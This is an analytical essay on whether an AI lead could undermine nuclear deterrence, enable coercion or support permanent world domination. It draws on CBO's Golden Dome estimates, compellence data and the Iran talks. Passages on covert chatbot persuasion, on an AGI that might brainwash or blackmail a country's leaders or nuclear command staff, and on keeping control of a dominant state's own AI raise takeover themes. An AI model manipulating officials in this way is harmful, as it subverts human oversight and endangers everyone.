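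The Pentagon has kept most of the design secret. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, therefore costed a design of its own that would do roughly what the order asks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes its four layers of interceptors:

- 7,800 satellites that carry interceptors and could engage up to 10 long-range missiles launched almost simultaneously
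- three ground sites with 60 large interceptors each
- four more ground sites with 48 smaller interceptors each
- 35 regional sites with radars and shorter-range interceptors

CBO estimates that this would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The satellites account for $743 billion of that but could stop only 10 missiles at once, because a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one country and most of them are out of reach at any moment. If the system needs two shots at each of 10 missiles, it must always have 20 interceptors within reach, which requires 7,800 in orbit. Air resistance also brings each satellite down after about five years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites.

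The administration's figures are much lower. Trump announced a cost of $175 billion in May 2025 and said the system would be complete in three years. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, has since raised the official figure to $185 billion, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Guetlein says that outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about a classified design. CBO accepts that the real system may be smaller than the one it assessed, or that other parts of the defence budget may pay for some of it. The official figure also covers only about ten years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mostly on the number of interceptors in space.

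In an independent technical assessment, Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese missile attack in the foreseeable future. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades, but none of its systems has been shown to work against even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Lamb and Grego do not expect the existing ground-based system to reliably defend against more than a few missiles carrying simple countermeasures within the next 15 years.

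CBO may also have underestimated the number of satellites needed. Its design works out to 780 per missile. A panel of the American Physical Society put the number at 1,600 or more for each solid-fuel missile, according to *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026). Solid-fuel missiles burn out faster than liquid-fuel ones, so interceptors have less time to reach them. China's new silos are for solid-fuel missiles.

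The programme is still at an early stage. The Space Force has awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for work on space interceptors and expects to start connecting them to the rest of the system in 2028. DefenseScoop reported in August that the first large-scale tests mainly checked software and command systems (*Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In November a Republican-led committee cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with the previous year's money (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

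Lamb and Grego report that Golden Dome's leaders have narrowed its first goals to defending American leaders against a missile strike and the country against an emerging missile state such as North Korea.

### Whether AI could make interceptors cheap enough

Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and compliance take 21% to 22%. Production takes the remaining 31% to 51%. He thinks AI could do most of the work in the first two categories, which consist largely of thinking and writing.

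If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their present level, making rockets two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, production costs would also have to fall, by 68% at one company and 80% at the other. Production includes some office work, but also welding, assembly, launch operations and bought materials.

Pimpale replies that bought parts are expensive for the same reason as everything else. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, casing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers the supplier's engineering and testing, because the supplier sells too few trackers to spread that cost widely.

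This argument is good for equipment that companies make in small numbers, but weaker for a huge constellation. A supplier that sold 30,000 star trackers could charge far less for each without any help from AI. CBO's figure of $22 million per satellite already spreads the design cost over about 30,000 satellites, so AI has less left to save. Some of the testing is also physical: engineers shake, heat and freeze parts to check that they will survive launch and orbit. AI could plan those tests and probably reduce their number, but engineers would still need the test equipment.

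Cheaper rockets would not close the gap. CBO already assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, below today's typical price, and at that price launch made up less than 5% of the cost of the space layer.

Military equipment may offer larger savings than Rocket Lab's accounts suggest, because it needs more paperwork and staff with security clearances. Guetlein also hopes that AI and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, will make each interception cheaper. Automating office work could plausibly cut costs by a factor of two or three, based on Pimpale's evidence. A tenfold cut would also require cheaper factories and materials, and nothing in the companies' accounts supports a hundredfold cut.

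The attacker's savings also help only until the rival matches them. If the rival gets similar AI a year later and its missiles become ten times cheaper too, the ratio returns to where it started. A constellation finished after that point would be too late.

Even so, a tenfold saving could matter a great deal if combined with a first strike. China has built about 320 new silos. If the number of satellites needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, engaging one missile from every silo at the same time would take about 250,000 satellites, and the first set would cost $5.5 trillion. If a strike had already destroyed 95% of the silos, 16 missiles would remain. About 12,500 satellites could engage them, at a cost of $275 billion, or less than $30 billion after a tenfold fall in price.

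A full-scale attack would overwhelm CBO's Golden Dome design, but the design is roughly the right size for the missiles left after an American strike. The United States would still be relying on interceptors it had never used against a real nuclear attack, and the calculation fails completely if the rival launches before the strike lands.

### The rival's options, starting with the fastest

Bracken argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that no technological advantage lasts very long, because competitors copy it or come up with something better. A nuclear state that sees its deterrent weakening can respond in several ways, and the quickest take only hours.

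A rival that already has working sensors can raise its alert level and prepare to launch on warning. No other countermeasure restores as much of its ability to retaliate as quickly. If all 300 warheads in the first example are launched before the strike arrives, interceptors that stop 90% let 30 through instead of 1.5. In practice more would get through, because a defence built for 15 warheads would run out of interceptors.

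Launch on warning also adds a large risk of accidental war, since warning systems have given false alarms before. Even a small increase in the risk from each alarm adds up over time. To use invented numbers, suppose a country has one serious false alarm every five years, and each has a 1% chance of leading to a launch. The chance of an accidental nuclear war over 20 years is then about 4%. If a shorter deadline raises the chance per alarm to 5%, the 20-year chance rises to about 19%.

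Within days, the rival can send its missile trucks out of their garrisons, put more submarines to sea and move its bombers to other airfields. If this lowers the share of warheads the strike destroys from 95% to 80%, 60 warheads survive and six arrive. Bracken warns that AI may be able to find mobile targets by learning their habits. A missile truck that uses the same few roads every week would therefore gain less from leaving its base than one that picks its route at random.

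If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, where enemy navies could not follow them. James Fearon credits this suggestion to Andrew Lim in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Decoys take longer to build, but they help both before and after launch. Fake trucks use up the attacker's warheads, and fake warheads in space use up its interceptors. Suppose 15 real warheads arrive with ten decoys each, and the attacker has 100 interceptors but cannot tell real warheads from decoys. Even if each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, about seven real warheads get through.

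Decoys add little risk of accidental war. Dispersal adds more, because trucks that leave their garrisons look the same whether their government fears an attack or is planning one. If the other side wrongly concludes that an attack is planned, it may feel it has to strike before the rest of the trucks leave. Over time dispersal should lower the risk, since a government that expects its weapons to survive can wait and check a warning before responding.

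Building more warheads and launchers takes years. At the same rates of destruction and interception, an arsenal twice as large delivers twice as many warheads. Adding warheads to existing missiles doesn't help them survive an attack before launch, because destroying a missile destroys all the warheads on it. Extra silos do help, because the attacker has to use several warheads on each one, even though some may be empty. Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would work in the short term but doubts that it would keep working, because an attacker with cheaper factories might pay less to offset each silo than the defender paid to build it.

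A larger force could make accidental war less likely if the additional weapons are hard to find. Additional silos make it more likely. Because silos cannot move, their owner has a strong reason to launch from them early.

The rival could also use other weapons instead of ordinary missiles. Hypersonic missiles and orbital weapons can change course unpredictably, which makes them harder to intercept. An orbital weapon can also travel part of the way round the Earth and come down from an unexpected direction. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. Fearon thinks American missile defence and withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to Russia's decision to develop it. The rival might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's cities in advance. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have failed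 to stop despite great efforts.

These weapons would make retaliation possible even if missile defence were perfect, but developing a new one may take a decade. Some are also dangerous in peacetime. Weapons that arrive with little warning would push the other side towards launch on warning. A hidden bomb could go off by accident, and if police in Los Angeles found one in a warehouse, the discovery alone might start a war.

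The rival could attack the interceptors instead of avoiding them. Satellites in low orbit follow predictable paths, and the rival would need to destroy only enough of them to open a gap above its launch sites. TWZ notes that protecting 7,800 interceptors in orbit could add considerably to the cost. But attacking the interceptors in a crisis would look very much like the first step of a nuclear attack.

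Finally, a government could let officers launch without an order from the top, or build a system that launches automatically after an attack. It could delegate authority in a day, but a reliable automatic system would take years to build. Either would help if an attack killed the leadership or cut its communications, which is the situation the Soviet Perimeter system was meant for. Fearon suggests that if AI threatened the links to missiles in flight, crews could program the missiles on isolated computers and have no contact with them after launch. He calls this dangerous and compares it to the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

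Automatic launch carries the greatest risk of accidental war, because nobody would have the chance to decide that an alarm was false. Delegation keeps a person in the decision but increases the number of people who could make a mistake. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. They have not formally promised never to build one.

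A treaty could in principle make some of this unnecessary. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. He sees little reason for the leading state to agree, because only the trailing state would gain. The recent record is also discouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, partly because of American concern about China's growing arsenal.

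### What Chinese researchers fear and what China has built

Chinese military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises these warnings, which come from a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies in November 2026. Two of the researchers, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

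The studies are good evidence of what concerns Chinese specialists, but weaker evidence of what the United States can do or what China's leaders have decided. A quick decision would help the United States hit a missile truck that had stopped for a few minutes, but the American missile would still take time to reach it. Perry World House also expects armed forces to absorb AI slowly.

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, according to Zhang, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Besides the silos in three desert fields, China has introduced new missiles for trucks and submarines, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. The Defense Department also says China has started building the ability to launch on warning. Stanciuc reports that China is testing AI that would help its missiles evade defences.

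The growth in warheads greatly reduces an attacker's chance of stopping them all. If an attacker could still destroy 95% on the ground and intercept 90% of the rest, the chance that no warhead arrives would be 23% against 290 warheads, 4% against 620 and less than 1% against 1,000. The average number arriving would rise from 1.5 to 3 and then to 5. The attacker would need more weapons and interceptors just to keep the same percentages.

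AI does not explain how the buildup began. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, finds that Beijing set its scale during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016, long before today's AI models. China had come to see the United States as its main adversary, and its leaders worried that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to strike back. Some American officials think instead that China wants parity or the means to coerce its neighbours. Beijing says it keeps its forces at the minimum national security requires.

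If Zhang is right, AI could still affect how far the buildup goes. He expects the buildup's final size to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. A programme like Golden Dome could therefore lead China to add warheads years before any interceptor is ready.

### Capability and belief

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AGI would really do, and how soon it will arrive, than on what decision-makers believe about it. Missile defence illustrates this because, before a war, nobody can observe how well it would work.

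Suppose 15 Chinese warheads survive an American first strike, and American interceptors would stop 50% of them. A president who believes the interceptors would stop 90% expects 1.5 warheads to arrive, when the average would be 7.5. If Chinese leaders believe the 90% figure, their deterrent still works, but they may move to launch on warning and accept the risk of launching on a false alarm for protection they don't need. Chinese leaders who wrongly think the interceptors are useless might do nothing while their deterrent disappears.

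CBO also says the strategic effects of its own design are unclear, because they depend on how capable an adversary thinks the defence is and how the adversary responds. Secrecy about Golden Dome probably makes the problem worse, since Chinese planners who cannot see the design have reason to assume that it works. Pimpale likewise expects states to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times before anyone completes the projects they fear.

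*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies lessons from the Cold War to AI, and aims to make a state less dependent on such guesses. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and retaliate afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Their strategy is meant to avoid a disaster during the race to AGI, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

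The proposal responds to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that is confident it can recover has less reason to panic at news of a rival's breakthrough. China would gain this reassurance about its missiles only if it made its own forces resilient too, and these preparations are expensive. Mueller points out that a state pays most of the cost in advance, and that protecting only some weak points may achieve little, because an attacker can target the others.

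## Coercing a rival without fighting

A state that cannot safely disarm its rival may still hope to get its way by threatening it. Coercion would be the least damaging of the four outcomes for an AI leader, since it needs no war. It also depends most on the target, which has to decide that giving in is better than refusing.

### What a successful threat needs

In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. American warships surrounded the island and the air force prepared to attack, so Soviet leaders could see that the United States was able to act. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, delivered the most explicit threat in person to the Soviet ambassador. Soviet leaders clearly believed the president had approved it, according to *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011). The demand left Cuba's government in place,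 and the United States also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba.

The American threat was credible and backed by visible capability. It also came with a demand the target could bear and an assurance that the United States would show restraint if the target complied. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on crises between nuclear powers, notes that challengers often fail because they ask for too much or offer no assurances.

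Scholars generally expect compellence to be harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects their explanations. The challenger has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. Giving in is humiliating, and people tend to resist losing what they already have. A target that gives in may also invite further demands.

An AI lead would mainly improve the leader's military capability. It might also make the leader's threats more credible if the leader could attack at less risk to itself. But it would not make the leader's demands more modest or its promises more trustworthy.

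### When yielding costs less than refusing

A simple condition shows how these requirements fit together. Let P be the harm threatened, q the chance of suffering it after refusing, a the chance of suffering it after complying, and C the cost of complying. Refusing costs the target q × P on average. Complying costs C + a × P, because the harm may come anyway. The target therefore yields if

(q − a) × P > C

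If P is 100 and C is 40, q must exceed a by more than 40 percentage points. The table shows how a threat can fail.

| Case | P | q | a | C | (q − a) × P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target believes the threat and the assurance | 100 | 60% | 10% | 40 | 50 | Yields |
| Target doubts the threat | 100 | 30% | 10% | 40 | 20 | Refuses |
| Target doubts the assurance | 100 | 60% | 40% | 40 | 20 | Refuses |
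| Ten times the harm, but the threat is hard to believe | 1,000 | 3% | 0% | 40 | 30 | Refuses |
| Demand for near-total submission | 100 | 99% | 5% | 95 | 94 | Refuses |

Coercion weakens as much when a rival doubts the assurance that it will be spared if it complies as when it doubts the threat. This is a problem for a very powerful state, because if it could easily attack after a refusal, it could just as easily attack after compliance. If an AI lead raises the rival's estimates of the chance of attack after refusal (q) and after compliance (a) by 30 percentage points each, the rival has no more reason to comply than before.

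A challenger's strength can also raise C, the target's loss from conceding. Sechser has argued that a target has an extra reason to stand firm against a strong challenger, because the target's reputation matters more. A weak neighbour that wins one concession may be unable to enforce another, but a strong one can keep making demands. The target's loss from the first concession then includes any later concessions that may follow.

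In the last row, C approaches P. A government that surrendered its weapons, territory and independence would lose almost everything the threat could destroy, so it would yield only if it were almost sure that it would be punished for refusing and spared for complying. If C is at least as large as P, no threat works. This may often be true of leaders who expect prison or death after surrendering, even if their citizens would prefer to give in. A country that leads in AI might therefore be able to force China to leave a disputed reef but not to accept foreign rule.

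Real leaders do not calculate this neatly, and they may misjudge all four terms in the condition. Still, more destructive weapons improve only one of them.

### Threats that depend on a secret

A state cannot easily threaten a rival with a capability that stops working once the rival learns of it, such as a way to exploit a hidden flaw in the rival's command networks. Pimpale expects such capabilities to cause more harm than those a state can reveal, because a state can benefit from them only by using them.

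The leader could try to reveal a result while hiding the method. Suppose American officials gave Beijing a map of where Chinese submarines had been the previous month. The map would show that the United States could find the submarines, but not how. But the Chinese navy would change its routes, look for the sensors and investigate its own staff for spies. The United States would have to press its demand before any of these measures worked.

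The best capabilities for coercion are therefore ones that a rival can quickly understand but only slowly counter, such as a fleet of 100,000 drones. Cyberattack takes the least time to turn into a weapon, but it may be a poor basis for threats because engineers may be able to fix the software flaw it relies on within a week. Cyber threats could still work for a leader whose AI found new flaws faster than the rival could fix them. The leader could switch off the power in one city for an hour, and although the rival could then fix the flaw used, it would not know how many others the leader had found.

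### Contests of strength and auctions in risk

Even a visible and lasting advantage may not be enough to coerce a nuclear power. James Fearon compares a nuclear standoff to an auction in which the side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, by running a greater risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. Which side has more at stake then matters at least as much as which has the stronger conventional forces.

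In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon's main example for coercion is North Korea, which he also uses as an example of a weak state that its arsenal protects from invasion. American military superiority has given Washington no noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un stop developing nuclear weapons. Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than Washington, Beijing or Seoul cares about removing him. Nuclear weapons are only part of what keeps him secure, since Fearon notes that Seoul is also dangerously exposed to North Korea's conventional missiles.

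This example uses invented numbers to show how the auction works. Suppose a government will run a risk of nuclear war as long as the risk multiplied by the damage is less than what it would lose by backing down. Nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to either side. Kim values staying in power at 60 units, so he will accept a risk of up to 60%. The United States values his removal at 2 units, so it will accept up to 2%. If AI-designed missile defences cut the damage to the United States from 100 to 10, its limit rises to 20%, still far below Kim's. The damage would have to fall by about 97% before the United States would accept more risk than Kim.

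A smaller improvement could matter in a more even dispute. If both sides value a disputed island at 20, each will accept a 20% risk. Halving the damage one side would suffer raises the risk it will accept to 40%, so that side should win. An AI lead that weakened a rival's deterrent without removing it might therefore help the leader in disputes that matter about equally to both sides, but give it little leverage when the rival's survival is at stake.

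Sam Winter-Levy describes the same limit on coercion in the 80,000 Hours interview. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington can't make Moscow do whatever it wants, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over any issue it cares about enough. Fearon also doubts that new weapons would change this. AI may lead to more ways to harm a population from far away, but nuclear powers already hold each other's populations hostage.

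*Threading the Needle* describes how a challenger could coerce a nuclear rival below this limit. The challenger needs a conventional operation that would succeed while staying limited in area, targets, size and duration. It also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the target cannot credibly threaten to answer a local defeat with nuclear weapons. The target then has to choose between a bearable concession and a dangerous escalation. According to the article, such opportunities are likely to be rare, because the limits that keep an operation safe also make it harder to carry out successfully. A target can make them even rarer by adopting a policy of early nuclear use.

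AI could help a country coerce a rival such as China. A drone force that could disable a Chinese naval blockade in a day, without touching the mainland, would leave less time for accidents and misunderstandings. But the drones' sensors might also reveal China's mobile nuclear missiles. If China thought the drones were about to attack the missiles too, it would no longer see the operation as limited. An AI advantage that threatened China's nuclear forces could therefore make it harder to coerce China over something smaller.

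### What past threats show

To test when compellent threats work, Sechser collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force. He left out threats made during wars because those may work differently. Targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%.

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the same data to study nuclear weapons, but they counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand without the challenger using force. Sechser's original count includes the Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, but the stricter definition excludes it because Czechoslovakia complied only after some fighting.

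| Challenger's position | Definition of success | Success rate | Rate for other challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends more on its military than the target | Full compliance | 36% | 60% |
| Has nuclear weapons when the target has none | Full compliance | 18% | 46% |
| Makes a show of force | Full compliance | 50% | 13% |
| Has nuclear weapons | Full compliance without force | 20% | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons when the target has none | Full compliance without force | 16% | 33% |

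These figures do not show that strength makes threats fail. Strong states may be willing to issue threats that weak states would consider too likely to fail. Some targets may also give in to a strong state before it threatens them, so the data would include only threats against the more stubborn targets.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for such differences by controlling for the stakes, the conventional balance and other factors. They estimated a success rate of 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for the rest, a gap that was not statistically significant. Nuclear states were also less likely to make demands over territory or leadership (51% against 72%), so harder demands do not obviously explain their failures. When Sechser and Fuhrmann jointly modeled whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work, they again found no nuclear advantage.

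They give three reasons. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, such as a city or a hostage. A state that used them would suffer enormous diplomatic and political damage. And the survival of the state making the threat is rarely at stake, so targets doubt that it would accept that damage. In 1968 North Korea, which then had no nuclear weapons, seized the American ship *Pueblo* and refused to release it despite American threats. The United States could have destroyed Pyongyang, but that would not have brought the crew home.

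The first reason may not apply to AI. A challenger with drones that could find a ship's captured crew, defeat the guards and bring the prisoners out could threaten to take what it wanted. The drones could also be much easier to use than nuclear weapons, which would weaken the second reason. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results are good evidence against assuming that a terrifying weapon automatically gives its owner influence, but weaker evidence about precise weapons that a government would be willing to use.

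Sechser's finding on military spending also covers conventional strength, so it bears more directly on such weapons, but it is a simple comparison without controls. The result for shows of force fits the need for visible capability, though it could also arise because states mobilise mainly when they are serious.

Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises and found that the state with the superior arsenal was more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional forces. He argues that, as in the even dispute over an island, a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the superior state is more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

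The two sides count different things. Kroenig asks who won a crisis between nuclear states, whether or not either made a compellent threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that the standard crisis data, which they say Kroenig used, include cases without any coercion. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages. The data record this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had not threatened Moscow.

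Kroenig's sample is also small. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, counts 26 disputes in it and reports that his result disappears under reasonable alternative models. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind coercive superiority incoherent and its historical evidence selective.

Kroenig's cases are closer to a confrontation between the United States and China, because both sides had nuclear weapons. But he measures superiority by the size of arsenals and their delivery vehicles. An AI leader's advantage would lie in finding and stopping the other side's weapons, which could matter even if its own arsenal were smaller. Sechser's data include 33 threats against targets that, like a disarmed rival, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only six (18%) succeeded, although the sample is small enough that three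 more successes would have raised the rate to 27%. Most of those targets were much less powerful than China, and none had just lost its deterrent.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Israel have recently tried to use superior force to make Iran give up much of its nuclear programme. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries could attack it without risking nuclear retaliation. Israel attacked in June 2025, and American and Israeli strikes hit nuclear sites, including the complex at Isfahan. Iran then barred international inspectors from the bombed sites.

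The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, an important shipping route. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 18 June, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and would have waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. The governments missed the 17 August deadline for a final agreement.

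*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed diplomacy on 9 November. Three days later President Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal. The following day the International Atomic Energy Agency reported regular traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan that probably hold Iran's enriched uranium, and asked for access to count the uranium. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) concludes that the war did not destroy the nuclear programme. Iran's security chief has refused to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

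In early December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran was still willing to negotiate but did not trust the United States. He wanted Washington to first meet seven Iranian demands or take other steps to build confidence. He added that Iran was better prepared for war than it had been for the last one.

Under the yielding condition, q must have been high after two attacks, but a was also high because Iran had little reason to believe that complying would keep it safe. By November, q had probably fallen. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the midterm elections, and the Arms Control Association thinks Trump is unlikely to escalate because both parties would object. Iran also had a threat of its own by then, because the war had raised costs for American consumers.

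The memorandum was a partial concession, and the talks may still succeed. Even if they do, this will not be a case of coercion without fighting. Better AI might have helped the attackers locate the uranium and perhaps seize it, in which case they would not have needed Iran's consent, but it would not have made their promises easier for Iran to believe. A nuclear-armed target would present the same difficulties and could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

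### Persuasion and subversion

AI might also influence a rival without any threat, by changing what its people want or by leaving them too divided to act. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers, but giving money is a much smaller step than betraying one's government.

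People who talk to a canvasser know that someone is trying to persuade them, whereas a foreign government would often want to hide its involvement. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

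If a foreign state secretly controlled the chatbots that a fifth of a country's voters used, a one-point effect on those users would move national opinion by 0.2 points. That might change the result of a very close vote, but it would not make a country give up territory. Open persuasion works much better, but the target government could warn people about a foreign chatbot or block it. The experiment covered one policy over eight weeks, so a longer campaign or a better model might have a larger effect.

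Fearon thinks it "fanciful" that AGI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He expects it to add to the distrust and division that social media already cause, which make it harder for a society to act together. Dividing a society in this way requires much less than persuading it. China might be able to delay American help for Taiwan just by keeping Congress arguing for three weeks, without convincing voters that its claim was just. But division is an unreliable way to get concessions, because a government that is too divided to resist may also be unable to agree to them.

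AI could instead target a few important people. Fearon considers an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, or the staff of its nuclear command system, and says he does not know what could be done about it. Such an ability could bypass deterrence entirely. The donation and chatbot experiments don't show that this is possible, because neither tested whether people would act against their own country under pressure.

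### Why a rival might concede early

The best argument that AI could enable coercion is that a rival may give in before the leading state can disarm it. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give a state unrivalled power to coerce its adversaries. Chinese leaders who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent in two years would have a reason to negotiate now, while they still had it.

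Suppose Chinese leaders think their countermeasures have a 50% chance of preserving the deterrent. If the countermeasures fail, the United States will impose terms under which China loses 80. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 40, so a settlement today with a loss of 30 looks better. China might accept it even though no American weapon has yet threatened its submarines.

The historical record cannot rule this out, because Sechser's cases end in 2001 and none involved a major power that expected AI to remove its deterrent. Downes and Glaser's theory in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) partly supports the argument. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time, and they argue that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help when states had not taken it into account before the crisis. A sudden AI breakthrough could create such an advantage.

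However, an early settlement has to hold after the shift in power that prompted it. If China stops its countermeasures as part of the deal, the United States could later break the deal and impose the harsher terms. If the chance of that is 30%, China's expected loss from settling is 45, which is worse than waiting. Settling is better only if the chance is below 20%.

China could also sign the agreement and keep working in secret, or put its missiles on higher alert. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that leaders who believe falling behind threatens their state's survival may have strong incentives to attack the leading state's AI programme first. He also notes that China might be content to follow and exploit American advances, in which case it would have less reason to attack or concede.

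A rival is most likely to concede early when the demand is limited and the leading state can limit its own ability to demand more. For instance, the United States might get China to accept a cap on its missiles by accepting inspections and limits on its own interceptors. The most convincing assurance would be to let China keep enough hidden submarines to retaliate, but that would preserve the deterrent that the American advantage was supposed to remove.

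## Dominating the world permanently

A state that dominated the world would not need its rivals to trust its promises, because they could no longer resist it. But it would have to keep succeeding for as long as it wanted to stay dominant, whereas a navy only has to sink an invasion fleet once. If the state shut down every rival AI project this year, it would have to do so again next year, when its rivals would know more about how it finds them.

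### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one "sufficient to enable" its owner "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The owner could use it to create a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His earlier definition, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, adds that this agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world government would be one if no state or company could defy it.

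Pimpale finds the idea of a singleton too vague, so he proposed a narrower test of whether an actor could, and plausibly would, halt its rivals' technological progress while advancing its own. He argues that an actor who meets this test will eventually dominate the world, because only its technology keeps advancing.

An actor could pass Pimpale's test well before it dominated anyone. If China accepted an American freeze on Chinese research but kept 1,000 nuclear warheads, the United States might pass the test while still being unable to give Beijing orders about anything else.

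An actor that could dominate the world might still decide that the losses would be too great. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes an advantage that makes success almost certain from an "overwhelming" one that also keeps losses small. With only the first, the United States could defeat China but might prefer not to. A confrontation would divert resources from its fast-growing economy and lose it the gains from trade. American cities would also be at risk if some Chinese missiles survived.

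### What permanence adds to victory

To turn a victory into permanent dominance, a state has to detect and stop every rival project, govern or deter the people it has defeated, survive changes of leadership at home, and keep control of its own AI. AI could help with all of these, though it also creates the last problem.

AI could search for rival projects by comparing satellite images, electricity use, chip shipments and intercepted messages from around the world. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power, but small ones are easier to hide, and a project may eventually need only a small one. If better methods each year halved the number of chips a project needs, one that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years.

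Even a small chance of missing each secret project adds up over many projects. In an invented example, a project takes five years and the dominant state has a 50% chance of detecting it each year, so it has only a 3% chance of finishing undetected. But if rivals start 30 such projects over a century, there is a 61% chance that at least one finishes. Raising the yearly chance of detection to 72% would cut this to 5%, so good surveillance might be enough if projects take years. It would not be enough if they took only one year, because each would then have a 28% chance of finishing. Nobody knows how long a project will take once AI does most of the research.

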